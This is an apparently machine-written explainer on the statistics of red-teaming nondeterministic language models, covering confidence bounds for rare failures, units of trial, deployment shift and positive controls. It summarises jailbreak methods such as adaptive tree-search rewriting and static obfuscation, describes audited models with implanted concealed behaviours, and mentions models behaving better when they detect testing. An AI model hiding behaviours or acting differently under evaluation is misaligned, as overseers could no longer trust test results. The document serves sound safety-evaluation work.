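# Statistical Assurance from Repeated Red-Team Runs on Nondeterministic Models

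## Why a model that passed one test can fail the next

Red-teaming means attacking a system to learn how it fails before real users or adversaries find out. With a language model, the red team (people, a script or a second model) writes prompts meant to draw out harmful text or actions, and a human or automatic grader decides which responses count as harmful. AI developers run these tests before they release a model. But the same model, given the same prompt, may refuse a hundred times and comply on the next attempt. A run of tests with no failures therefore shows only that the failure rate is below some limit, which the testers have to establish.

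Much of this randomness is there by design. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The divisor T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible openings, a refusal with a score of 2 and a compliant one with a score of 0. The compliant opening has a probability of 12% at T = 1 and 1.8% at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead, which is called greedy decoding. Each token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one unlikely draw near the start can change the whole answer.

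*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much refusals vary with random seed and temperature. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each, and a grading model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 settings. Much of this variation was between refusal and partial help, and counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average from 24.9% to 11.4%. Even then, about one prompt in nine could pass or fail a single test depending on the seed and temperature.

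### Where the variation enters

The attack prompts can be random as well as the responses, because automated attackers are often language models too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, gave a single instruction per dangerous substance to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals, and sampled 100,000 different attack queries from it. A red team that takes 100 queries from such an attacker runs a different test each time, and the wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used Grok-3 to produce 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful queries. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording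 and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

Graders also vary. Larsen looked at prompts for which a model gave byte-identical answers under all five seeds, so any change of label had to come from the grader. The grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at a temperature of 1, gave mixed labels on 9 of 154 such prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1 of 643 for Llama 3.1 8B. Switching graders changes the results more than rerunning the same one. On the same 35,005 responses, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6% as full compliance and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 8.3%.

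For agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a command line, the environment is another source of variation. A tool call can time out, or a machine can run short of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Scores also vary when the setup is held fixed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on 500 software-repair tasks, repeating each configuration ten times. A configuration's overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst runs, and paired runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. These experiments measured coding success rather than harm, but an agent under attack relies on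 the same kinds of models, tools and machines.

The problem also doesn't fade quickly as models improve. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, a composite that includes this consistency score. They did not test attacks.

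### Temperature zero

In practice, a model's outputs still differ at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

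*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces the cause to how servers batch requests. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the processor splits up long sums. The rounding in one user's request therefore depends on how busy the server is. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, it can reverse their order.

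In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed a model's most likely next word changing between runs on the same question. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by a hundredth of a point. They ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With 16-bit numbers (BF16), one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, it was zero. They attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads. Horace He disagrees, because the same matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on one processor gives exactly the same bits, and the results change only when the batch size does. The consequence for a tester is similar either way, because the tester controls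 neither the provider's hardware nor its traffic.

The variation can be eliminated, but the model then runs more slowly. He rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the same fix for SGLang, a widely used serving engine.

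Determinism helps an engineer replay a failure but does little to help estimate how often failures happen, since 1,000 identical answers to one prompt count as only one observation. Greedy decoding may also misrepresent a product that runs at a higher temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding model solved 20.4% of tasks at temperature 0 and 31.4% at temperature 1 with the same software around it. Failure rates can also rise or fall with temperature, so the test should use the deployed system's settings.

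### Failure rates and confidence

A *failure* is an output or action that meets the written definition of the harm under test. A *trial* is one independent opportunity to fail, such as one prompt with one response, or one whole attack campaign. The *failure rate* is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated population ends in failure. Jones and colleagues define the *elicitation probability* of a prompt as the probability that it produces a failure when the model is sampled once.

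If a trial is one prompt with one response, the failure rate is the average elicitation probability over the population of prompts, so very different populations can have the same failure rate. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts. If 10 of them fail half the time and the rest never fail, the failure rate is 0.5%. If all 1,000 fail an average of once in 200 attempts, it is also 0.5%. In the first population, an attacker who finds one of the 10 bad prompts needs about two attempts to get a failure. In the second, an attacker can use any prompt but needs about 200 attempts.

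A test can only estimate a model's failure rate, so testers report an *upper confidence bound*. At 95% confidence, the method used to compute the bound would put it below the true failure rate in at most 5% of repeated tests. Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials, sees no failures and reports a rate below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If a thousand testers each ran 300 trials on such a model, about 49 would see no failures and falsely report a rate below 1%.

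The chance that a model which passes has a failure rate below 1% also depends on what kinds of model go into the test, so it is not necessarily 95%. Suppose 950 of 1,000 models have a failure rate of 1% and the other 50 have a rate of 0.1%. After 300 trials each, about 47 of the worse models and 37 of the better ones will have no failures. More than half of the models that passed then have a failure rate of 1%, even though only about 5% of the models with that rate passed. To state a probability for one particular model, a tester must also assume how common good and bad models were before the test.

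The 95% confidence level also accounts only for random sampling error, not for a grader that misses harms, trials that duplicate one another, or attackers who use prompts from outside the stated population.

### Ten thousand samples per query

Angell and colleagues studied how much testers can miss by checking only one answer per query. They used 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording designed to defeat a model's safety training). Five open models with safety training answered each query once by greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. A grading model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The researchers also used the 10,000-sample results to check their importance-sampling estimator, which aims to reach such figures with far fewer samples.

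| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% is five of 313 queries. The safety ranking also reversed, with Llama-3.1-8B giving harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at low sample counts but to more beyond 1,000 samples per query.

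The right-hand column gives the share of queries that break at least once in k attempts (ASR@k, with k = 10,000), rather than a failure rate per attempt, and it can only rise as k grows. A query with elicitation probability p yields at least one failure in k samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1/10,000, that is 0.01% after one sample and 63% after 10,000. The experiment therefore shows that most of these queries have a nonzero probability of eliciting a harmful answer, not that Llama-3.1-8B answers harmfully most of the time. It also shows that one answer is not enough to distinguish a probability of zero from one of 1/10,000.

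Two features of the design make the jump look larger than sampling alone would. The comparison changes the decoding method as well as the number of samples, although the number of broken queries kept rising with more samples at a fixed temperature of 1. Grading errors also add up over repeated samples. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of queries as broken after 10,000 answers each, even if the model never failed. But the actual grader, which was used for both models, left 82% of queries unmarked for Olmo-3-7B after the same number of answers. Grading errors could therefore account for Llama's 74% only if the grader erred far more often on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

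In a second experiment, reported in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) adapted stress testing from electronics to measure the average failure rates of four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. A shallow phase took three answers per prompt at temperature zero and scored them as in a standard benchmark. A deep phase took 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. In the shallow phase, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had nearly the same safety scores, 0.989 and 0.978. In the deep phase at temperature zero, they failed on 7.8% and 19.5% of answers respectively, so Gemma failed about 2.5 times as often.

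Broadwater interprets this as risk that shallow testing obscures, but depth cannot be the whole explanation, because taking more samples makes an average failure rate more precise without raising it. Some of the gap comes from scoring, since the benchmark gives half credit to an answer that neither refuses nor plainly helps, while the deep phase counts it as a failure. Applying the benchmark's scoring to the deep-phase labels still gives Gemma only about 0.88, well short of 0.978, so something else must have differed between the phases. Counting only plainly harmful answers as failures lowers the rates to 1.3% and 5.4% and raises their ratio to more than 4.

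The finding about individual prompts is better supported. For all four models, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower in the deep phase, as one would expect if many prompts fail occasionally.

### A million queries a day

Occasional failures matter when a service handles many queries. Angell and colleagues use the example of a service with a failure rate of one in a million and a million queries a day, which would produce one failure a day on average. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and the chance over a week is 99.9%. At a billion queries a day, the same rate would produce about 1,000 failures daily.

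A failure rate has to be measured on the same kind of traffic it is multiplied by. A rate measured on harmful requests is of little use for estimating failures in a day's ordinary queries unless one also knows how many of those queries are harmful. But even a red team that drew 10,000 trials from exactly the right traffic would have a 99% chance of recording no failures.

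## Choosing the claim and the unit of trial

Before running any trials, testers should write down the claim they want the results to support. Otherwise nobody can tell whether 10,000 clean trials are enough, or whether they tested the right thing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, puts defining objectives in the first of its three groups of practices.

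A complete claim might read: "On single requests sampled from attack generator G, the assistant, running with its production system prompt, filters and temperature, writes a ready-to-send phishing email less than 1% of the time, at 95% confidence." This specifies the harm, the population of inputs, the system configuration, the rate and the confidence level. Redefining the harm, drawing from another population or switching off a filter can each change the true rate, even if the model stays the same. Kaur (2026) therefore argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone.

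In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) build a similar list into what they call a probabilistic threat model, which consists of the criteria for a successful attack, a distribution over the attacker's goals, and conditions such as the attacker's resources and information. They keep the success criteria separate from the grader that applies them, because the grader can be wrong.

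Testers who choose the definition of harm or the set of prompts after seeing the results can pick the one on which the model did best. Kaur recommends registering in advance the harm categories, the rates to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria.

### Can fail, rarely fails, never fails

To show that a model *can* fail, a red team needs one failure that it can reproduce. The example is more convincing if the procedure rarely reports a failure by mistake. If it does so 1% of the time, the finding is up to 100 times more likely from a model capable of the harm than from one that isn't. A clean run is almost no evidence that the model can't fail, because failures may be rare.

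An observed failure does not necessarily refute the claim that a model fails *at most at rate p* on a stated population. Suppose 520 prompts yield one harmful output, and the testers want to know whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. They would expect about five failures at 1% and two or three at 0.5%. Seeing only one therefore favours the lower rate, by a factor of nearly seven on Kaur's formula, even though it proves that the model can fail.

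No amount of sampling can establish that *no attacker* will make the model fail, because attackers choose their own inputs and can invent methods that the red team never tried. Testers can only make claims about attackers with stated limits. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sets the limit by how much an attacker spends. The nonprofit built a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques and used it to look for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker searching the same way would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

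FAR.AI calls this "not a certificate of safety" and notes that for some of the models it tested, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes universal jailbreaks in every system AISI had tested, although some models required increasing amounts of expert time. A skilled team may still jailbreak a model that withstands a $14,000 search with one toolkit.

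### These prompts, or prompts like them

A rate claim can be about the exact prompts in the test or a wider population of similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all potential questions similar to them.

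A failure rate can describe a fixed set of prompts or the population they were drawn from. Suppose a model always fails on 10 of 100 red-team prompts and never fails on the other 90. Its failure rate on those 100 prompts is exactly 10%. If the prompts are a random sample from a large population, the 95% interval for the population's failure rate runs from about 5% to 18%. Rerunning the same 100 prompts won't narrow that interval, because each prompt gives the same result every time. When results do vary between runs, repeats average out the variation within each prompt, but only new prompts reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing a sample of the population.

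NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, compares the two measures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The intervals are wider for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed questions but not over the wider population. A common shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also use generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. These give narrower intervals but require more assumptions.

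The wider claim depends on the test prompts resembling a random sample from the population. Red-team prompts often don't, since people write them to be effective or keep them because they worked. One solution is to define the population as the output of the program that generates the prompts, such as the attacker model that Jones and colleagues used. The claim then covers only the prompts that program produces, in the proportions it produces them.

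### What counts as one trial

With a fixed list of prompts, the unit of trial can be a prompt or a single response. In an adaptive attack, each message depends on the model's last reply, so the unit is the whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred probes in one such campaign has run one trial. Kaur requires a second trial to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

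Suppose ten campaigns of 100 probes each end without a failure. Counting the probes as 1,000 independent trials gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on the chance that a single probe produces a failure. The correct count is ten trials, which gives a 95% bound of about 26% on the chance that a whole campaign produces at least one failure, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%.

Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2 is an example of mixed units. By Kaur's account, the card describes a test on 328 held-out prompts, four of which drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. With the prompt as the unit, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 1, giving 1,640 responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones.

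The failure rate per response therefore cannot be recovered. If one harmful response in five was enough to flag a prompt, the flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. If a prompt's flag depended on its average score instead, the 324 other prompts could have produced more. The 1,640 responses are also not independent trials. About half of the responses to one flagged prompt went wrong, which suggests that responses to the same prompt tend to fail together.

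Kaur considers the per-response rate more relevant to deployment because users receive responses rather than prompts. That is right for a user who asks once, but the per-prompt rate is more useful when an attacker is willing to send the same prompt five times. Reporting both counts and the number of responses per prompt would have covered both cases.

### From test inputs to deployment

A clean test on inputs drawn from a distribution Q gives an upper bound on the failure rate under Q, but by itself it gives no bound under the distribution of deployment inputs, P. Suppose a model always fails on requests in one dialect and never on anything else, and that dialect makes up one in 100,000 of the prompts in Q. A test of 1,000 prompts then has a 99% chance of finding no failures. If a company deploys the model in a region where 90% of requests are in that dialect, it will fail 90% of the time.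 The test result was correct for Q, and a larger clean test from Q would still have given no bound under P.

To connect the two, testers need an assumption about how much P can differ from Q. If no input is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test, then

failure rate under P ≤ c × failure rate under Q

With a bound of 0.5% under Q and c = 4, the failure rate in deployment is at most 2%. If the assumption may not hold for a share u of the traffic, the testers must add u to the bound, since all of those requests could fail. With u = 3%, the bound rises to 5%, and most of it comes from traffic the test did not represent. In the dialect example, c would be 90,000, which makes the bound useless.

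Some evidence suggests that benchmark prompts differ from real traffic. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows only that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, and they weren't designed to. Comparing them with real attacks would require a large public collection of attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none.

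A bound on the failure rate for one type of attack doesn't apply to other types. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested 7,826 harmful requests on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Static obfuscation, which disguises a request with a fixed encoding or template, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An adaptive tree search, in which a second model rewrote the prompt in response to the target's replies, succeeded in 8.52% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.02% on Fable 5. With almost 47,000 static attempts per model, a tester could have reported a tiny failure rate with a narrow interval, but the adaptive rate was about 50 times higher on Opus 4.8 and more than 100 times higher on Fable 5.

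The unit of trial accounts for part of this gap. One adaptive attempt can include many rewrites of a request, while each of the six static disguises counted as a separate attempt. But even if every static success had come from a different request, the disguises would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5, still far below the adaptive rates.

### Positive controls

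A red team that finds no failures may have tested a safe model or used a procedure that rarely finds them. To tell these apart, the team can run the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the failure, and record how often the procedure finds it.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and further training made the model less likely to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the best added tool, which generated varied texts for the model to complete.

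The success rate on unsafe models is only half of what testers need, because a procedure may also "succeed" on models whose risk is acceptable. Kaur writes q₁ for the probability that one run of the procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ for the same probability with an acceptable model. After n independent runs without a success, the odds that the model is unsafe equal the earlier odds multiplied by

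[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The rates in this table are illustrative.

| Procedure | q₁ | q₀ | Clean runs | Odds of an unsafe model fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark, one prompt per run | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 1.3 |
| Campaign that separates the models well | 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| Campaign that separates them poorly | 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |
| Campaign that does not separate them | 90% | 90% | any number | 1 (no change) |

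All three campaigns succeed on 90% of unsafe models, but one clean run of the first is stronger evidence of safety than five of the second, and a clean run of the last is no evidence at all. A high q₀ can arise when the "harmful" requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 such requests and found one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it would not violate the usage policies behind the set under any reasonable reading, so an attack that gets an answer provides no evidence about the model's safety.

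Given the AuditBench investigator's average success rate of 35.5%, one failed audit lowers the odds of a hidden behaviour by about a third at most, and by less if the investigator also raises false alarms on clean models. Repeating the audit may not help much, because the success rate varies widely between behaviours. With chat access alone, the investigator identified an implanted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. A control therefore gives evidence only about failures similar to the one implanted in it. If the model under test can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the control will also make the procedure look more sensitive than it is.

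### Comparing attack success rates

People often use attack success rates to rank models or attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for doing so. The underlying quantities must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and the reported rates must measure them accurately (measurement validity).

One comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, an older open model, fails the first condition. The published success rates were 89% for an attack that varies the sampling settings and 31% for one that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. But the 89% came from picking the most harmful-looking of 392 responses per request, and the 31% from a single response. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% has a 98% chance of producing at least one failure in 392 responses, so the two figures can't show which attack is more effective.

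Grading can break the second condition even when the units match. In a constructed example, Chouldechova and colleagues consider two models that each truly fail on half of all requests, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. The grader misses more real failures on one model and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, although the models are equally unsafe. The grader's accuracy alone would not reveal the problem, so they recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each model and, where relevant, each attack.

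## Bounding a failure rate from few or no failures

Suppose a red team runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, each trial passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 clean trials the bound is 0.0998%, or about one in 1,000. At any higher rate, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces 0.05 with 0.01, which raises the bound to 0.15%.

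### The rule of three

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The approximation is close at n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%.

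That comparison comes from Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, who wanted surgeons to use the rule. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound ranged from 0.4% of operations for the largest series to 12% for the smallest. The higher figure reflects the smaller number of patients and isn't evidence that those surgeons were more dangerous. Similarly, a bound of 3% after 100 red-team trials with no failures is an upper limit on the model's failure rate, not an estimate of it.

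### The exact bound for any number of failures

If the test finds k failures, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. It is the value of p that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and with k = 0 it reduces to the formula above. Most statistical software can compute it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses it in that form to bound how often a guardrail, a model that screens requests, misses an attack.

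| Trials | 95% upper bound, 0 failures | 1 failure | 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.66% | 6.16% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.57% | 2.08% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.063% |

The first failure raises the bound by almost 60%, so a plot of the bound over successive runs falls smoothly until that failure and then jumps. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a single prompt sampled many times. At a temperature of 0.7, the model gave no harmful answers and the interval shrank steadily towards zero. At a temperature of 1, it gave four, and the interval jumped each time. With one fixed prompt, the method bounds only the probability that this prompt elicits a harmful answer.

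Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which divides the allowed error between a lower and an upper limit. This is the default in many software packages. After n trials with no failures, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, so 3,000 trials give 0.12% rather than the one-sided 0.10%. Either figure is legitimate, but the one used has to be identified in the report.

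The Clopper–Pearson bound is "exact" in the sense that its error rate never exceeds 5%, though the error rate is often much lower. With 300 trials, for example, the bound can't go below 0.99%, so it is never wrong for a model whose true failure rate is 0.5%.

### Planning the number of trials

To plan a test, solve the zero-failure equation for n instead of p:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, below 0.1% takes 2,995, and below 0.01% takes 29,956. Each tenfold reduction in the rate requires about ten times as many trials.

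These are the smallest possible tests, and even a good model will often fail them. If the target is 0.1%, a model with a true failure rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A larger test can allow a few failures. The bound stays below 0.1% with one failure in 4,742 trials or two in 6,294. A model with a true rate of 0.01% meets the target 92% of the time with the first of these larger tests and 97% with the second.

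The red team has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it plans 2,995 trials, sees a failure and then extends the test to 4,742, it gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds unless it uses the methods for repeated looks at the data.

### Why ordinary error bars fail

Many evaluation reports compute error bars from the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem. For an observed failure rate p̂, the 95% interval is

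p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With no failures, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether the red team ran three trials or 3,000. One failure in 3,000 trials gives an interval from −0.03% to 0.10%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is no higher than the exact bound for 3,000 trials with no failures.

The formula estimates the spread of the results from the results themselves, so a run without failures gives an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested how often intervals from this formula contain the true value by simulating thousands of small evaluations, with true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates the spread by resampling the observed data, also did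 badly, and it too gives zero width when every result is the same.

When failures are rare, coverage can fall far below 92.5%, even with more than a few hundred trials. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and the red team runs 1,000 trials. It will see no failures 37% of the time, and the interval will then have zero width and exclude the true rate. The interval therefore covers the true rate only about 63% of the time. Coverage depends on the expected number of failures, which here is one, rather than on the number of trials.

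Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide and prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which computes the spread from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. A narrower interval with the right average coverage is a reasonable choice for estimating a benchmark score, but guaranteed coverage matters more for a safety claim. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.090%, but a model with a failure rate just above that would have no failures in 3,000 trials 6.7% of the time, not 5%.

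### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, then after *k* failures in *n* trials the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*. The prior has roughly the same effect as observing *a* failures in *a* + *b* earlier trials. The 95% upper bound is the 95th percentile of the updated distribution. The failure rate has a 95% probability of lying below it, but how reliable that probability is depends on how well the prior is justified.

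Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 3,000 clean trials, it gives a 95% bound of 0.100%, almost the same as Clopper–Pearson. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice for someone who claims no prior knowledge, gives 0.064%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how far apart the answers can be. In its example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The old agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients. A doctor who expects about the same rate from the new agent, and is 95% sure that the rate is below 0.75%, can use Beta(0.042, 27.96) as a prior. The last column of the table adds the case of a single reaction.

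| Prior | 95% bound, 0 reactions in 167 | 1 reaction in 167 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Jeffreys | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Based on the old agent | 0.11% | 1.6% |

With no reactions, the highest bound is 16 times the lowest. A single reaction would reduce that ratio to less than two and move the lower end of a two-sided interval above zero. *First time seeing a rare event* uses the Jeffreys prior to get an interval from about 0.1/n to 4.7/n after one occurrence in n observations.

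Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should choose a prior that reflects what they already know. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both put half their probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent. They also warn against using a cautious bound as an input to a further calculation. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives in the same screening programme. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% if the test's false-positive rate was set to the rule-of-three bound, and 5.3% if it was set to the average rate under a prior based on expert advice. Using the higher false-positive rate looked conservative but made the danger to the child look smaller.

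A red team rarely has prior evidence as solid as that for the old contrast agent. The previous version of a model is the obvious source for a prior, but developers test a new version because training may have changed its behaviour. A prior that assumes the behaviour is unchanged can supply most of the reassurance before the first trial. Readers of a report that uses such a prior also need to see the result under a uniform prior.

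### How far a clean run should shift belief

Kaur applies the same odds formula as for positive controls to two failure rates: an elevated rate p and an acceptable rate of p/2, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. After n clean trials, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by a factor of

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

which is close to e^(np/2) when p is small. One failure in n trials is twice as likely under the higher rate as far as the failing trial is concerned, but the n − 1 clean trials still favour the lower rate. For 520 trials, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests, the two results compare as follows.

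| Rates compared | Clean run favours the lower rate by | One failure favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 | the lower rate, by 6.8 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 | the lower rate, by 1.8 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 | the higher rate, by 1.5 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 | the higher rate, by 1.95 |

Observing one failure provides stronger evidence than observing none when p is below about 0.69/n, or 0.13% for 520 trials. Above that rate, observing none provides stronger evidence, because a model with the higher rate would probably have failed at least once. At 0.27%, a single failure provides no evidence either way.

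In Kaur's decision rule, the factor by which a clean run must shift the odds is the prior odds that the model is unsafe, multiplied by how many times as bad it is to deploy an unsafe model as to delay needlessly. If the prior odds are even and the unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad, the required factor is 100. Reaching it takes 915 trials to separate a failure rate of 1% from 0.5%, 9,204 to separate 0.1% from 0.05%, and 92,097 to separate 0.01% from 0.005%.

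Kaur also calculates how often an unsafe model would pass existing test suites without a failure, which the paper calls false certification. The calculation needs only the size of the suite and an assumed failure rate:

| Suite | Prompts | 95% bound after a clean run | Chance of a clean run at a true rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
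| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
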